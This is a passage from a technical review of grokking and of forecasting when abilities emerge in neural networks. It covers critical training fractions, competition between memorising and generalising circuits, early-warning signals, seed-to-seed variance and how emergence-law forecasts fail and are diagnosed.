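Power and colleagues measured the effect of the training fraction most closely using a table of permutations. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and the table gives the result of applying any one reordering after any other, so it has 14,400 entries. When the training data made up around 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Over five percentage points, that compounds to a factor of between 5 and 8. The time needed to memorise the training examples hardly changed.

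Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, fitted a formula to the number of steps t before a network generalises:

t(r) = a × r^(−γ) + b

Here r is the training fraction in per cent, and a, γ and b are constants fitted to each task. For addition modulo 97, γ is 7.73, and the formula gives about 1,500 steps at a fraction of 50%, 5,600 at 30%, 18,500 at 25% and 97,000 at 20%. For the permutation table, γ is only 1.18.

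In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained simpler networks without attention on two modular arithmetic tables, using 384 combinations of settings. Generalisation time scaled as the training fraction to the power −2.04, so doubling that fraction made the networks generalise about four times faster. Doubling their width made them generalise only 1.2 times faster.

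The table converts these results into a common measure.

| Source | Task | Slowdown when the fraction falls from 30% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | permutations | 5.4 to 7.6 times |
| Notsawo and colleagues | addition modulo 97 | 3.3 times |
| Notsawo and colleagues | permutations | 1.2 times |
| Kataria | addition and division, pooled | 1.5 times (slightly extrapolated) |

In all of these studies, networks take longer to generalise when they train on a smaller share of the examples. How much longer varies widely, even for the same permutation table and network design, so a forecaster can't rely on an exponent from one set-up in another. Kataria's slope is probably too shallow for small fractions, because the fit leaves out runs that failed to generalise within 150,000 steps and its smallest fraction is 30%.

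These formulas also predict that a network given any fraction of the examples above zero will generalise after a finite time. There could instead be a critical amount of data below which a network never generalises, however long it trains. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart because a network that hasn't generalised by the end of an experiment might have done so with more training. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports no grokking on modular addition and subtraction at fractions of 25% or less, after 15,000 to 30,000 passes through the training examples, and concludes that generalisation is impossible below that threshold. But in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023), a network given 12% of an addition table reached full accuracy after about 18 million passes. The 25% threshold therefore seems to reflect how long the networks trained.

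### A critical fraction derived from the table

With a theory, researchers could calculate the threshold without the long wait. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, derived a threshold from the addition table. They used ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same sum, which leaves 55 sums. Their toy network gives each number k a position E_k, which it adjusts during training. To add two numbers, it sums their positions and passes the result to a decoder, which outputs the answer.

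Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. If its positions satisfy E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and also outputs 14, even though the network never trained on that example. Generalisation therefore depends on how the network arranges the positions.

Training can force the embeddings into the right arrangement. If 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 are both training examples, and the decoder gives the same answer only for identical inputs, then E_5 + E_9 must equal E_6 + E_8. Every pair of training sums with the same answer adds another such equation. With enough equations, the only possible arrangement is an evenly spaced line, E_k = a + kb, which gives the right answer for every sum in the table.

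Counting equations gives a rough estimate of how much data this takes. Ten positions on a line are ten unknowns, but shifting or stretching the whole line makes no difference, so eight independent equations determine the arrangement. If the training set contains m sums with the same answer, they provide m − 1 equations. A random 22 of the 55 sums, or 40%, covers between 13 and 14 of the 19 possible answers on average, so it provides about eight equations, which is just enough if none of them is redundant.

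Liu and colleagues' full calculation, which checks for redundancy, also predicts a transition when networks train on about 40% of the examples. When they trained networks on different fractions, the time to reach the evenly spaced arrangement changed abruptly at about the same fraction. They also calculated how quickly the arrangement should settle above this threshold. Real networks generalised faster with more data, as predicted, but the number of steps they took didn't match the predictions.

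The match at 40% is impressive because the prediction can be made without training a network. However, it applies to a network with addition built into its design and to a very small table. The number of sums grows with the square of the number of symbols, while the number of equations needed grows only linearly, so the required fraction shrinks as the table grows. For the numbers 0 to 96, fewer than 300 of the 4,753 sums, or about 6%, would provide enough equations by the same count. Liu and colleagues note that their 40% agrees with Power and colleagues' findings, but those come from much larger tables, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues also saw a transformer arrange its numbers in a circle as it learned addition modulo 53, which suggests that structure matters there too, but they did not derive a critical fraction for the transformer.

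### Competition between memorising and generalising

Varma and colleagues explain the threshold by how efficiently the network can implement two kinds of circuit, their term for an internal mechanism that produces answers. A memorising circuit stores the answer to each training question, while a generalising circuit works the answer out. Both can answer every training question correctly.

Training pulls the weights in two directions. Larger weights make correct answers more confident, which lowers the prediction error, while weight decay penalises large weights. The network minimises the sum of the two:

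total loss = prediction error + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights, and training gradually strengthens efficient circuits and weakens inefficient ones. Grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. The network memorises first, then slowly replaces its stored answers with the general method.

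A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each additional example it stores, while a generalising circuit already handles new examples. With only a few examples, the memorising circuit is more efficient. The two circuits are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and above it the network should eventually generalise.

To test this, Varma and colleagues used addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data that nearly all of their output came from a known general method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given level of confidence, while the weights the generalising networks needed stayed the same size.

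Varma and colleagues had to estimate the critical size from experiments because this theory, unlike Liu and colleagues', doesn't give a number for it. They used the theory to predict two behaviours near the critical size that, as far as they knew, no one had reported.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Ungrokking is grokking in reverse. It could occur when a network that has learned the whole table continues training on only a small part of it. If that part is smaller than the critical size, memorising it is the more efficient solution, so weight decay should slowly dismantle the general method, even though the network already answers every question in that part correctly. Varma and colleagues predicted that accuracy on the rest of the table would collapse once the part was small enough. They also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not change the final accuracy, because it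 affects how fast the network changes but not which circuit is more efficient.

Both predictions held. Accuracy dropped from near perfect to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost the same. Ungrokking also occurred on many other tables.

Semi-grokking is a late rise to a middling score. Close to the critical size, neither circuit has much of an advantage, so a network might end up with a mixture of both, though the theory doesn't require this. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six clearly ended in this state, one of them with a score of 83%. Other networks passed through it. The network trained on 12% of the table reached 55% after about 8 million passes, stayed there for another 10 million, and then generalised fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of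 the others would have done the same with more time, so semi-grokking may often be temporary.

Varma and colleagues also conclude that the critical size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds. In the experiments, networks that started with the general method fell to about 70% accuracy when trained on 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network that started from scratch needed about 2,000 sums to reach a similar score. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that wider networks generalise from less data, so the critical size also depends on the network's width.

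Kataria's results seem to contradict the claim that weight decay affects only how quickly networks generalise, but the runs may have been too short to tell. Nearly all the networks generalised with a weight decay of 1.0 or more, while fewer than 60% did at 0.1, and Kataria conjectures that weak weight decay makes memorisation permanent. Every run stopped at 150,000 steps, however, and many of the networks with weak weight decay had generalised by then, so the rest may only have been slow. In Power and colleagues' million-step run, the network generalised without weight decay. That result is also a problem for Varma and colleagues, whose explanation relies on weight decay. They accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that ordinary training has a similar but weaker effect.

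### Warnings from early in a run

Both theories concern how much data a network needs, but a developer watching a single run wants to know whether that network is about to generalise. Notsawo and colleagues looked for a sign of this in the first 400 steps. They noticed that the training loss of networks that later generalised tends to oscillate early on, and measured the oscillation by removing the slow trend from the loss and computing the variance of what remained. They did this for a grid of learning rates and weight decays at several training fractions, including 50%. The map of variance across the grid looked similar to the map of accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps.

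If the pattern is reliable, researchers could identify unpromising settings after 4% of the training and abandon them. But Notsawo and colleagues show only that the maps resemble each other. They don't give a threshold for predicting generalisation or count false positives, and large learning rates can cause oscillations without any generalisation. The signal also doesn't indicate when a network will generalise.

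Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, instead measures how much a network's weights would differ if it trained on the same two small batches of examples in the opposite order. A growing difference means that the error is curving sharply around the current weights. Xu tested this signal on translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on counting how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence. The signal rose before generalisation in all 15 of the bracket runs that generalised and in 11 of the 12 command runs.

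In the slowest runs, the signal appeared in the first tenth of the time to generalisation, so it is a poor guide to when the network will generalise. Xu fitted a formula to predict the number of steps remaining, but for the slowest command run it gives about 140,000, more than the 115,000 steps the whole run took. Only two networks in these experiments failed to generalise, too few to measure the rate of false alarms.

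In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tracked the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples. They raised an alarm when a simple model of how these probabilities were changing stopped fitting. On new runs of modular addition, the alarm caught four of the five networks that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps in advance, but it also went off for six of the twelve that did not. A more sensitive setting caught all five but raised false alarms on eleven of the twelve. On another group of runs, the original setting caught none of the networks that grokked. An early signal can therefore look convincing on networks that generalise but be of little use for predicting which ones will.

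### Forecasting each run separately

Howe dealt with this problem by forecasting induction, an ability whose mechanism researchers understand. Induction means continuing a sequence from earlier in the text, and it takes two components. If "Kim" was followed by "Lee" earlier, one component marks "Lee" as the token that came after "Kim". When "Kim" appears again, the other component searches for the token with that mark. The search can't work until the marking component exists, which makes the marking component a natural precursor.

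Howe trained 30 networks with identical settings but different seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the starting weights. The networks acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A forecast based on the settings alone would predict the same step for all 30. The precursor ranked them almost exactly in order (rank correlation 0.977) and appeared a median of 975 steps before induction did. A threshold on the training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting the change as it happened.

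Howe used the precursor to predict that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps later. Howe publicly pre-registered this rule before the test runs existed and scored each test only once.

The proportional rule that later replaced this fixed delay is based on 80 runs in which the precursor typically appeared 84% of the way to induction. The rule multiplies the warning step by 1.11 and 1.36 to get the ends of the interval, so a warning at step 5,000 forecasts induction between steps 5,550 and 6,800. That interval is more than four times as wide as the original one, which makes the rule's success in all five pre-registered runs less impressive than it looks.

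Howe built 33 networks to be incapable of induction, and they were as informative as the successes. The precursor never formed in the first ten that trained on text without repetition, although Howe had expected it to form and cause false alarms. The next token in that text depended only on the current one, so a network gained nothing by looking further back.

The simple rule failed in one language, which Howe designed so that looking back one token helps. Howe then added a second signal, the first faint sign of copying. The combined rule raised no false alarms on the 33 networks, and it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the ten networks that could learn induction in this language. Zero false alarms in 33 networks is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

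Howe also looked for the precursor in language models that other groups had trained and published with checkpoints. In Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the marking component was clearly present after about 1 billion tokens, when the models could barely copy. By the next checkpoint, at about 2 billion, they copied well. The first OLMo model had the precursor at 8 billion tokens and passed the threshold for induction at 12 billion. OLMo 2 had the precursor but showed no sign of induction at 1 billion tokens, and it had passed the threshold by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion.

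The order was the same in all three families, so the precursor isn't specific to Howe's artificial languages. The timing rule remains untested on these families because the checkpoints are too far apart. All five Pythia series also acquired induction at the same checkpoint, which leaves no differences between runs to predict.

### From small tables to language models

The training fraction has no clear counterpart in language modelling, because nobody can list all possible text and hold back a known share of it. Grokking networks also train on the same few thousand examples thousands or even millions of times, so they can memorise the examples before they generalise.

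Varma and colleagues' explanation of a sharp transition requires a quick, inefficient way of memorising and a slow, efficient way of generalising, with nothing in between. A language model uses many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the researchers expect these to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning. There is therefore no reason to expect the whole model to change at one critical amount of data.

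The experiments show that an ability absent at the end of a training run may still appear with more training. Networks that a researcher would have judged to have failed at 30,000 passes were correct on the whole table after 18 million. A flat score in a language model may likewise mean only that the ability has not appeared yet, and it is even less conclusive because larger models can also differ from seed to seed in whether they acquire a skill.

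Howe's forecasts come closer to what a developer needs, but they give little warning. If the precursor appears 84% of the way to an ability, the ability arrives at only about 1.19 times the compute spent so far, compared with up to about four times for Snell and colleagues' emergence law. But Howe can say how often the intervals are right, while six predictions are too few to establish this for the emergence law.

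The method also requires knowing the precursor, which no one does for most abilities that worry safety planners, such as deception. Howe's 466 grokking runs suggest that general-purpose signals are a poor substitute. On handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, but the warning disappeared when the training method changed. On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5%. Developers of the largest models also train each one only once, so they have no similar runs for calibrating an interval. Howe thinks the most useful practice they could borrow is testing an alarm, before relying on it, on smaller models deliberately prevented from learning the ability.

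## Why predictions fail and how the cause is found

Too few finetuning runs, an unlucky pretraining run or a formula of the wrong shape can each move a predicted emergence point by a tenth of a nat or by more than a nat, so the size of an error isn't enough to identify its cause. To find the cause, researchers repeat the forecast with one thing changed and measure how much the predicted point moves.

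### Gaps in the finetuning data

For their four main tests, Snell and colleagues removed the latest checkpoints to measure how far ahead the emergence law could predict. They also refitted the law without the smallest or largest data fractions, with only one of the two random subsets drawn at each fraction, and with only a few checkpoints. The table gives each forecast's error in nats.

| Runs used in the fit | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
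|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| Without the smallest fraction | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.071 |
| Without the two smallest | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.634 |
| Without the three smallest | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.988 | 1.513 |
| Without the largest fraction | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Without the two largest | 0.005 | 1.017 | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Without the three largest | 0.016 | 0.332 | 0.089 | 0.044 |
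| First random subset only | 0.006 | 0.244 | 1.557 | 0.179 |
| Second random subset only | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Last six checkpoints | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.075 | 0.118 |
| Last five | 0.047 | 0.032 | 1.165 | 0.130 |
| Last four | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.734 | 0.076 |
| Last three | 0.159 | 0.013 | 0.986 | 0.039 |
| Every other one of the last six | 0.019 | 0.070 | 1.663 | 0.033 |
| The other three of the last six | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.224 |

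Sixteen of the 56 entries below the first row fail the 0.1-nat standard: one on GSM8K, three on MMLU, and six each on CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, the forecast depends on the smallest fractions. Without the three smallest, the error rises to about 1 nat on CommonsenseQA and 1.5 nats on CoLA. The simplest case, in which the elbow moves along a straight line in log D, shows why. Suppose a forecaster measures the elbow at 4,000 and 500 examples, then extends the line to the five examples in a prompt. An error of 0.01 nats in the elbow at 500 shifts the forecast by 0.03 nats. If the smaller measurement is at 2,000 examples instead, the same error shifts the forecast by almost 0.10 nats, which is nearly the whole tolerance.

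Predictions for CoLA depend especially on the smaller data fractions because the full-data runs show no elbow. Removing the two smallest fractions only raises the lower end of the range from 1/128 to 1/64 of the data, but the error grows tenfold. On some of the small CoLA runs, the score kept improving after the model began to overfit, so Snell and colleagues used the score, rather than the loss on held-out examples, to decide when to stop training. Stopping by the loss would probably have given lower scores and made the elbows appear too late.

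MMLU shows the opposite pattern. Its forecast still works without the three smallest fractions but misses by 1.017 nats without the two largest. Snell and colleagues note the exception without explaining it. A likely reason is that all the curves in the fit share one slope, and the large fractions, where more checkpoints score above chance, mostly determine it. If only one checkpoint scores above chance, different combinations of slope and elbow can fit it equally well. For example, a checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 nats that scores 5 points above chance implies an elbow at 2.05 if scores rise by 100 points per nat, but at 2.10 if they rise by 50.

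The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. On CommonsenseQA, predictions from the first random subset at each fraction have an error of 1.557 nats, while predictions from the second, which is the same size, have an error of 0.035. Predictions from the first subsets also fail on MMLU and CoLA, while those from the second succeed on all four tests.

A forecaster can compare the forecasts from the two subsets without knowing the true emergence point. Given the errors in the table, the two forecasts must differ by at least 1.5 nats on CommonsenseQA, 0.17 on MMLU and 0.14 on CoLA, and by at most 0.03 on GSM8K. Treating large differences as a sign of failure would give false warnings, since the forecasts from both subsets together succeeded on every test. But the comparison correctly identifies GSM8K as the most stable of the four.

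Spacing the checkpoints well can make up for having few of them. On GSM8K, the last three checkpoints give an error of 0.159 nats, while taking every other one of the last six gives 0.019 or 0.044, depending on the starting point. On CommonsenseQA, one spaced set of three does better than the last five checkpoints, but the other misses by 1.663. Going from the last six checkpoints to the last five removes the one trained on 42 billion tokens, a fifth as many as the next one, and raises the CommonsenseQA error from 0.075 to 1.165. That early checkpoint was needed for an accurate prediction, although Snell and colleagues expected the latest checkpoints to be the most informative.

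They suggest borrowing from active learning, the study of which data point to collect next. Lourie, Cho and colleagues have worked out a plan of this kind for scaling laws. An error at a model size near the middle of the range has little effect on the extrapolated loss, and an error near either end has more, so a forecaster can tolerate rougher measurements in the middle. Their plan also accounts for how quickly extra runs reduce the error at one size. With M randomly chosen combinations of settings, the expected error shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of settings that matter. Quadrupling the runs divides the error by 16 if γ is 1, but only by 4 if γ is 2. They have not yet tried the plan in practice.

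### Narrow intervals around wrong values

As in the tests with the latest checkpoints removed, the uncertainty intervals gave little warning of failure. In 14 of the 16 failed fits, at least 95% of the sampled emergence points also lay more than 0.1 nats from the observed one. In the worst three-checkpoint fit on CommonsenseQA, the point estimate was off by 1.663 nats, and the middle 90% of the samples were off by 1.667 to 1.781 nats. That range is about 0.11 nats wide, narrower than the 0.19-nat interval around the successful GSM8K forecast.

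Wide intervals don't reliably indicate that a forecast has failed. The GSM8K forecast using only the last four checkpoints succeeded with an error of 0.080, even though the errors of the sampled points ranged from 0.072 to 4.925.

The sampling procedure helps explain this. Each chain of samples starts at the best fit, and the chosen temperature keeps the samples centred on it, so if the best fit is wrong, they usually gather around the wrong value. The interval's width then reflects how much worse the neighbouring curves fit, and the samples may never include a quite different curve that fits almost as well.

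A plausibility check works better for the largest errors. Eight of the 16 failures miss by more than 0.9 nats, and a forecaster could reject all eight without knowing the true emergence point. They place emergence at a loss either below 0.85 nats or above 2.8 nats. A loss below 0.85 is far lower than the 1.5 nats that the largest Llama 2 model reached. If emergence happened above 2.8, checkpoints with losses below 2 nats would already be well past it, but they still score close to chance.

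Another visible symptom is a best fit far outside its own interval. When the two largest MMLU fractions are missing, the best fit is wrong by 1.017 nats and the samples by 1.482 to 1.985, so they differ by at least 0.46 nats. Six of the failures, with errors between 0.118 and 0.244 nats, produce no absurd value. To find those, a forecaster has to refit the law with different parts of the data removed and check whether the prediction stays about the same.

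### Chance differences between training runs

All these refits use the same pretraining run. A network trained with the same data and settings but a different seed might acquire the ability earlier, later or not at all. To study this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 networks of each size, differing only in their seeds. At many sizes, the scores fell into a low group and a high group.

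The split can create a jump where the underlying change is gradual. If a share q of runs succeed with an average score s, and the rest fail with an average score f, the average over all runs is

average score = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Suppose that failing runs score 25% on a four-option test and successful ones score 60%. As the share of successful runs, q, rises from 10% to 90%, the average score climbs steadily from 28.5% to 56.5%. A developer who trains only one model of each size sees a score of 25% at some sizes and 60% at others instead of this gradual rise.

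Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition networks. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually. However, the group of successful runs appeared suddenly when the networks reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads (the components that select which earlier tokens to use). Zhao and colleagues regard this as the minimum capacity for the task. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, so judging from single runs would have overestimated the network size the task needs.

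Repeating the experiment with full-sized language models would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the smaller model scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the copies split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. All copies of the larger model scored around chance or better with 10% MMLU questions.

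The loss on the answers also split into two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. A dip test, which measures how far a set of values departs from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave a probability below 0.1% that such a split would arise by chance. The training loss across 80 seeds, however, had a single smooth peak. Runs with almost the same training loss could therefore differ in whether they had the skill, which is a problem for any method that predicts ability from loss alone.

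Larger networks can differ more from run to run than smaller ones. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks on questions that fit two grammatical rules, then tested which rule each network had learned. Networks with three layers all scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. A forecast based on the three-layer networks could have got the six-layer average right and still been wrong for almost every six-layer network.

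Later evidence comes from complete pretraining runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the prompt contains a sequence and then repeats it without its last token, which the model has to supply. They recorded the first checkpoint at which the model ranked the correct token first. This checkpoint varied between models of the same size, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten models succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

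The probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier network mainly lacked the right attention patterns, and the rest of it was nearly ready to do the task.

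Researchers trained a network on an artificial task, predicting a row of coloured cells from nearby cells in the previous row. They lengthened the rows to make the right attention pattern harder to find. With rows of 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned almost immediately when they biased its attention towards the right cells. They suggest that each attention head searches separately for a useful pattern, which would explain why extra heads help and why the timing of emergence depends on luck. If so, emergence points should vary most for abilities that require picking a few relevant tokens out of a long text.

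### An emergence point as a distribution

If runs gain an ability at different losses, the task has no single emergence point for a given line of models. Forecasters can instead define q(L) as the share of runs that have the ability by the time their loss falls to L, and state which share a forecast refers to. A developer planning a budget might want the loss at which half of all runs have the ability. A safety planner would want the higher loss at which one run in twenty has it, because a single dangerous model is enough to cause harm.

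The observed point of emergence can move by a whole model size through luck alone. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at a small size, 50% at a medium size and 80% at a large one, and a developer trains one model of each. There is a 32% chance that only the large model succeeds, and a 32% chance that only the medium and large ones do. In another 20% of cases, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded, so performance appears to fall as size increases. Zhao and colleagues saw a version of this on a counting task, where the average score fell over some range of sizes but the average of the successful runs did not.

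Snell and colleagues check their forecasts against a single run at each larger size, so a method that found the median emergence point exactly could still miss the observed one. It is unknown how much this matters for tests like MMLU at billions of parameters, because the Pythia results concern elementary skills in models below 1 billion parameters, and the two groups of Qwen2.5 models differed mainly in whether they could follow the answer format. Du and colleagues' results suggest that the variation is modest, since their models of three sizes, each from its own run, rose above chance at the same loss.

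The direct test is to repeat the pretraining with several seeds and plot every run separately, since an average would hide the two groups. Ruling out a rare success takes many runs. If ten runs all lack an ability, the share of runs that would have it could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. After 80 such runs, the limit is about 4%. Publicly available model families with several seeds, such as Pythia, make the test practical for small models. For larger models, Zhao and colleagues' partial retraining is a less faithful substitute that takes less compute.

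### A formula of the wrong shape

Even with plentiful data and consistent runs, a forecast fails if the score doesn't follow the assumed curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined how often this happens, using published results for 46 tasks. Some earlier studies had found that a task score follows a straight line once one transforms the loss, for instance by taking its exponential. Only 18 of the 46 tasks did so closely, which is the 39% mentioned earlier. The other 28 fell into five groups:

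- inverse, where scores get worse as the loss falls
- nonmonotonic, where they change direction
- noisy, where they improve with a lot of scatter
- trendless, where they show no clear pattern
- breakthrough, where they stay flat and then rise suddenly.

The 39% counts only tasks that a straight line fits, so it understates how many an emergence law could handle. It treats breakthrough tasks as failures, but their flat stretch followed by a rise is the shape that Snell and colleagues' ReLU describes. Nonmonotonic and inverse tasks are a problem for the ReLU. Its floor is flat, so if scores dip before they climb, as they do in Wu and Lo's groups of hard questions, the fit has to put its corner somewhere in the dip.

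The text used to measure loss can also change the conclusion. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama follow the same curve when loss is measured on C4. When loss is measured on a collection of 100 programming languages, the C4 models seem much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, the RedPajama models seem better when loss is measured on C4 and worse when it is measured on code. A ranking of pretraining data by emergence point, like the one for the two versions of OpenLLaMA, could reverse in the same way. A forecaster can check for this without further training by measuring the existing checkpoints' loss on a second text and refitting.

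Small differences in set-up matter too. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two projects on ten shared tasks, using loss on C4 for both. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. The first had used fewer answer choices, and the projects also differed in model design and question format. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first project but looked trendless in the second, only because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. An apparent failure of the formula can therefore be another case of too little data. Lourie, Hu and Cho used only these two projects' data and models, and accept that better techniques for measuring and fitting might remove some of the irregularity.

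Two of these researchers later relied on the earlier rule that equal loss means equal ability when the pretraining data is the same. The HellaSwag and CoQA reversals don't contradict this rule, because they compare models trained on different data. But the rule doesn't resolve the problem found in the count of 46 tasks, where irregular curves were common even when the data stayed fixed. Under the rule, a single curve links loss to score, but that curve may have any shape. Lourie, Cho and colleagues accept this and still cite the 39%. They can compare model designs without knowing the shape, but predicting emergence requires guessing it for losses that no model has reached. The results on seeds are another exception to the rule, since runs on identical data can have almost the same loss but different skills.

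Two formulas can fit the same runs and lead to opposite conclusions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted loss curves in two ways when they compared normalisation before and after each main block of a network. Normalising after the block eventually gives better results if each design has its own loss floor, though only at sizes beyond any they tested, while normalising before the block stays better if the designs share a floor. They relied on the comparison near the data, where normalising before the block was better under either assumption. Emergence forecasts can't avoid the problem this way, because the few-shot elbow always lies outside the range of the finetuning runs. Rival formulas diverge there, as in the invented example of curves that agree at 500 examples and separate at five.

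Simulation can help a forecaster work out whether a prediction failed because the formula is wrong or because the data are too few or too noisy. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) includes a toy simulation in a discussion of how tricky scaling laws are to fit in practice. For the emergence law, a forecaster could choose a true elbow, use the formula to generate artificial scores with realistic noise at the available checkpoints and fractions, and run the whole fitting procedure on them. If the forecasts often miss by more than 0.1 nats, the real runs are too few or too noisy, since the formula is correct for the artificial scores. If the forecasts are accurate, a miss on the real data more probably comes from the seed, the formula or a measurement error.

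### An order for the checks

When a forecast is wrong, it makes sense to start with the checks that need no new training. Changing the formula should come last, even though it is very easy, because a flexible enough formula can fit an error from any other source and so hide it.

1. **The observed point.** Refit the elbow with some of the larger models' scores left out, and compare it with another definition, such as the first score above a threshold. If it moves by as much as the forecast missed, the forecast may have been right.
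2. **The score.** Read some of the answers and rescore them with a continuous measure. Scores far below chance on a multiple-choice test indicate a problem with the format. If the elbow disappears under the new score, the old one may have created it.
3. **The loss scale.** Confirm that every loss comes from the same text and tokenizer, then repeat the fit with losses from a second text. A forecast that succeeds on one and fails on the other has a measurement problem. If the later models had different pretraining data, the original law may not apply to them.
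4. **The spread of data.** Refit without the smallest fractions, without the largest, with each random subset alone and with different checkpoints. If the answers scatter more widely than the miss, more finetuning runs should come before any other explanation.
5. **The seeds.** Repeat the pretraining at a small size with several seeds and look for two groups of scores. A wide spread means that the forecast should give a probability at each loss, not a single point.
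6. **The formula.** Fit at least one rival curve and compare the forecasts. If both fit the runs equally well, the runs can't decide between them, and the honest forecast covers both.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues follow a similar order for loss. They first check whether they have tuned the settings thoroughly, then whether larger models are easier to tune and whether loss still tracks ability. They fit a scaling law only after these checks.

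The CoLA forecast is a good case for the procedure because it was 0.064 nats too late and both of its intervals missed. Snell and colleagues published no uncertainty for the observed point and no continuous score for this test, so the first two checks remain unresolved. The loss scale is unlikely to be the cause, since all the models had the same pretraining data and tokenizer. In the fourth check, the forecast from the first random subsets alone misses by 0.179 nats and the forecast from the second by 0.034, so the choice of finetuning examples is enough to account for an error of 0.064. An unusual pretraining run or a wrong formula may have contributed, but neither is needed to explain the miss.

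Knowing why a prediction failed isn't enough to fix the method. In hindsight, removing the two largest fractions would have cut the error on CoLA to 0.004 nats and on GSM8K from 0.022 to 0.005. On MMLU, the same change would have turned a successful forecast into an error of more than a nat.

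## How predicted and observed emergence are plotted and reported

Most readers see an emergence forecast in a plot, and the plot's axes, marks and omissions affect how accurate the forecast looks. Snell and colleagues present their main results in three kinds of plot.

### Score against loss

The first kind of plot shows test score on the vertical axis and pretraining loss on the horizontal axis. Loss decreases from left to right, so stronger models lie further right. Each dot is one checkpoint, tested few-shot or after finetuning. Each finetuning fraction has its own colour, and a line in that colour shows the fitted curve. The curves for larger fractions have elbows further left. A grey line extends the pattern to the few-shot case, and a separate mark shows the observed emergence point.

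The grey line's elbow shows where the ability was predicted to emerge, and the mark, which has no error bar, shows where it did. The elbow is to the left of the mark on MMLU, so that forecast was too early, and to the right on CoLA, so that one was too late.

Snell and colleagues predict only the elbow, but they draw the whole grey line to make the plot easier to read. The line takes its slope from the finetuning runs, so how well that slope fits the larger models' few-shot scores doesn't show whether the prediction succeeded. The slope still matters in practice. When they compared the two versions of OpenLLaMA, they noted that the version that emerges first could then improve more slowly, though they saw no sign of this on either test they plotted.

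The main figures also leave out some of the runs used in the fit, and the appendix plots all of them. Showing fewer points makes the colours easier to follow but can hide scatter that readers need to judge the fit. The vertical scales differ between tasks, with labels stopping at about 15% for GSM8K and 80% for CommonsenseQA, so equally steep lines can represent very different gains.

### The cumulative probability of emergence

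The second kind of plot also has a reversed loss axis, with a rising curve drawn over the few-shot scores. The curve's height at any loss is the estimated probability that the ability has emerged by the time the loss falls to that value. The curve is steepest at the most probable emergence point.

On GSM8K, the climb from 5% to 50% spans 0.066 nats, and from 50% to 95% it spans 0.124. Snell and colleagues describe this tail, in which the method locates the earliest likely point fairly precisely and the latest much less so.

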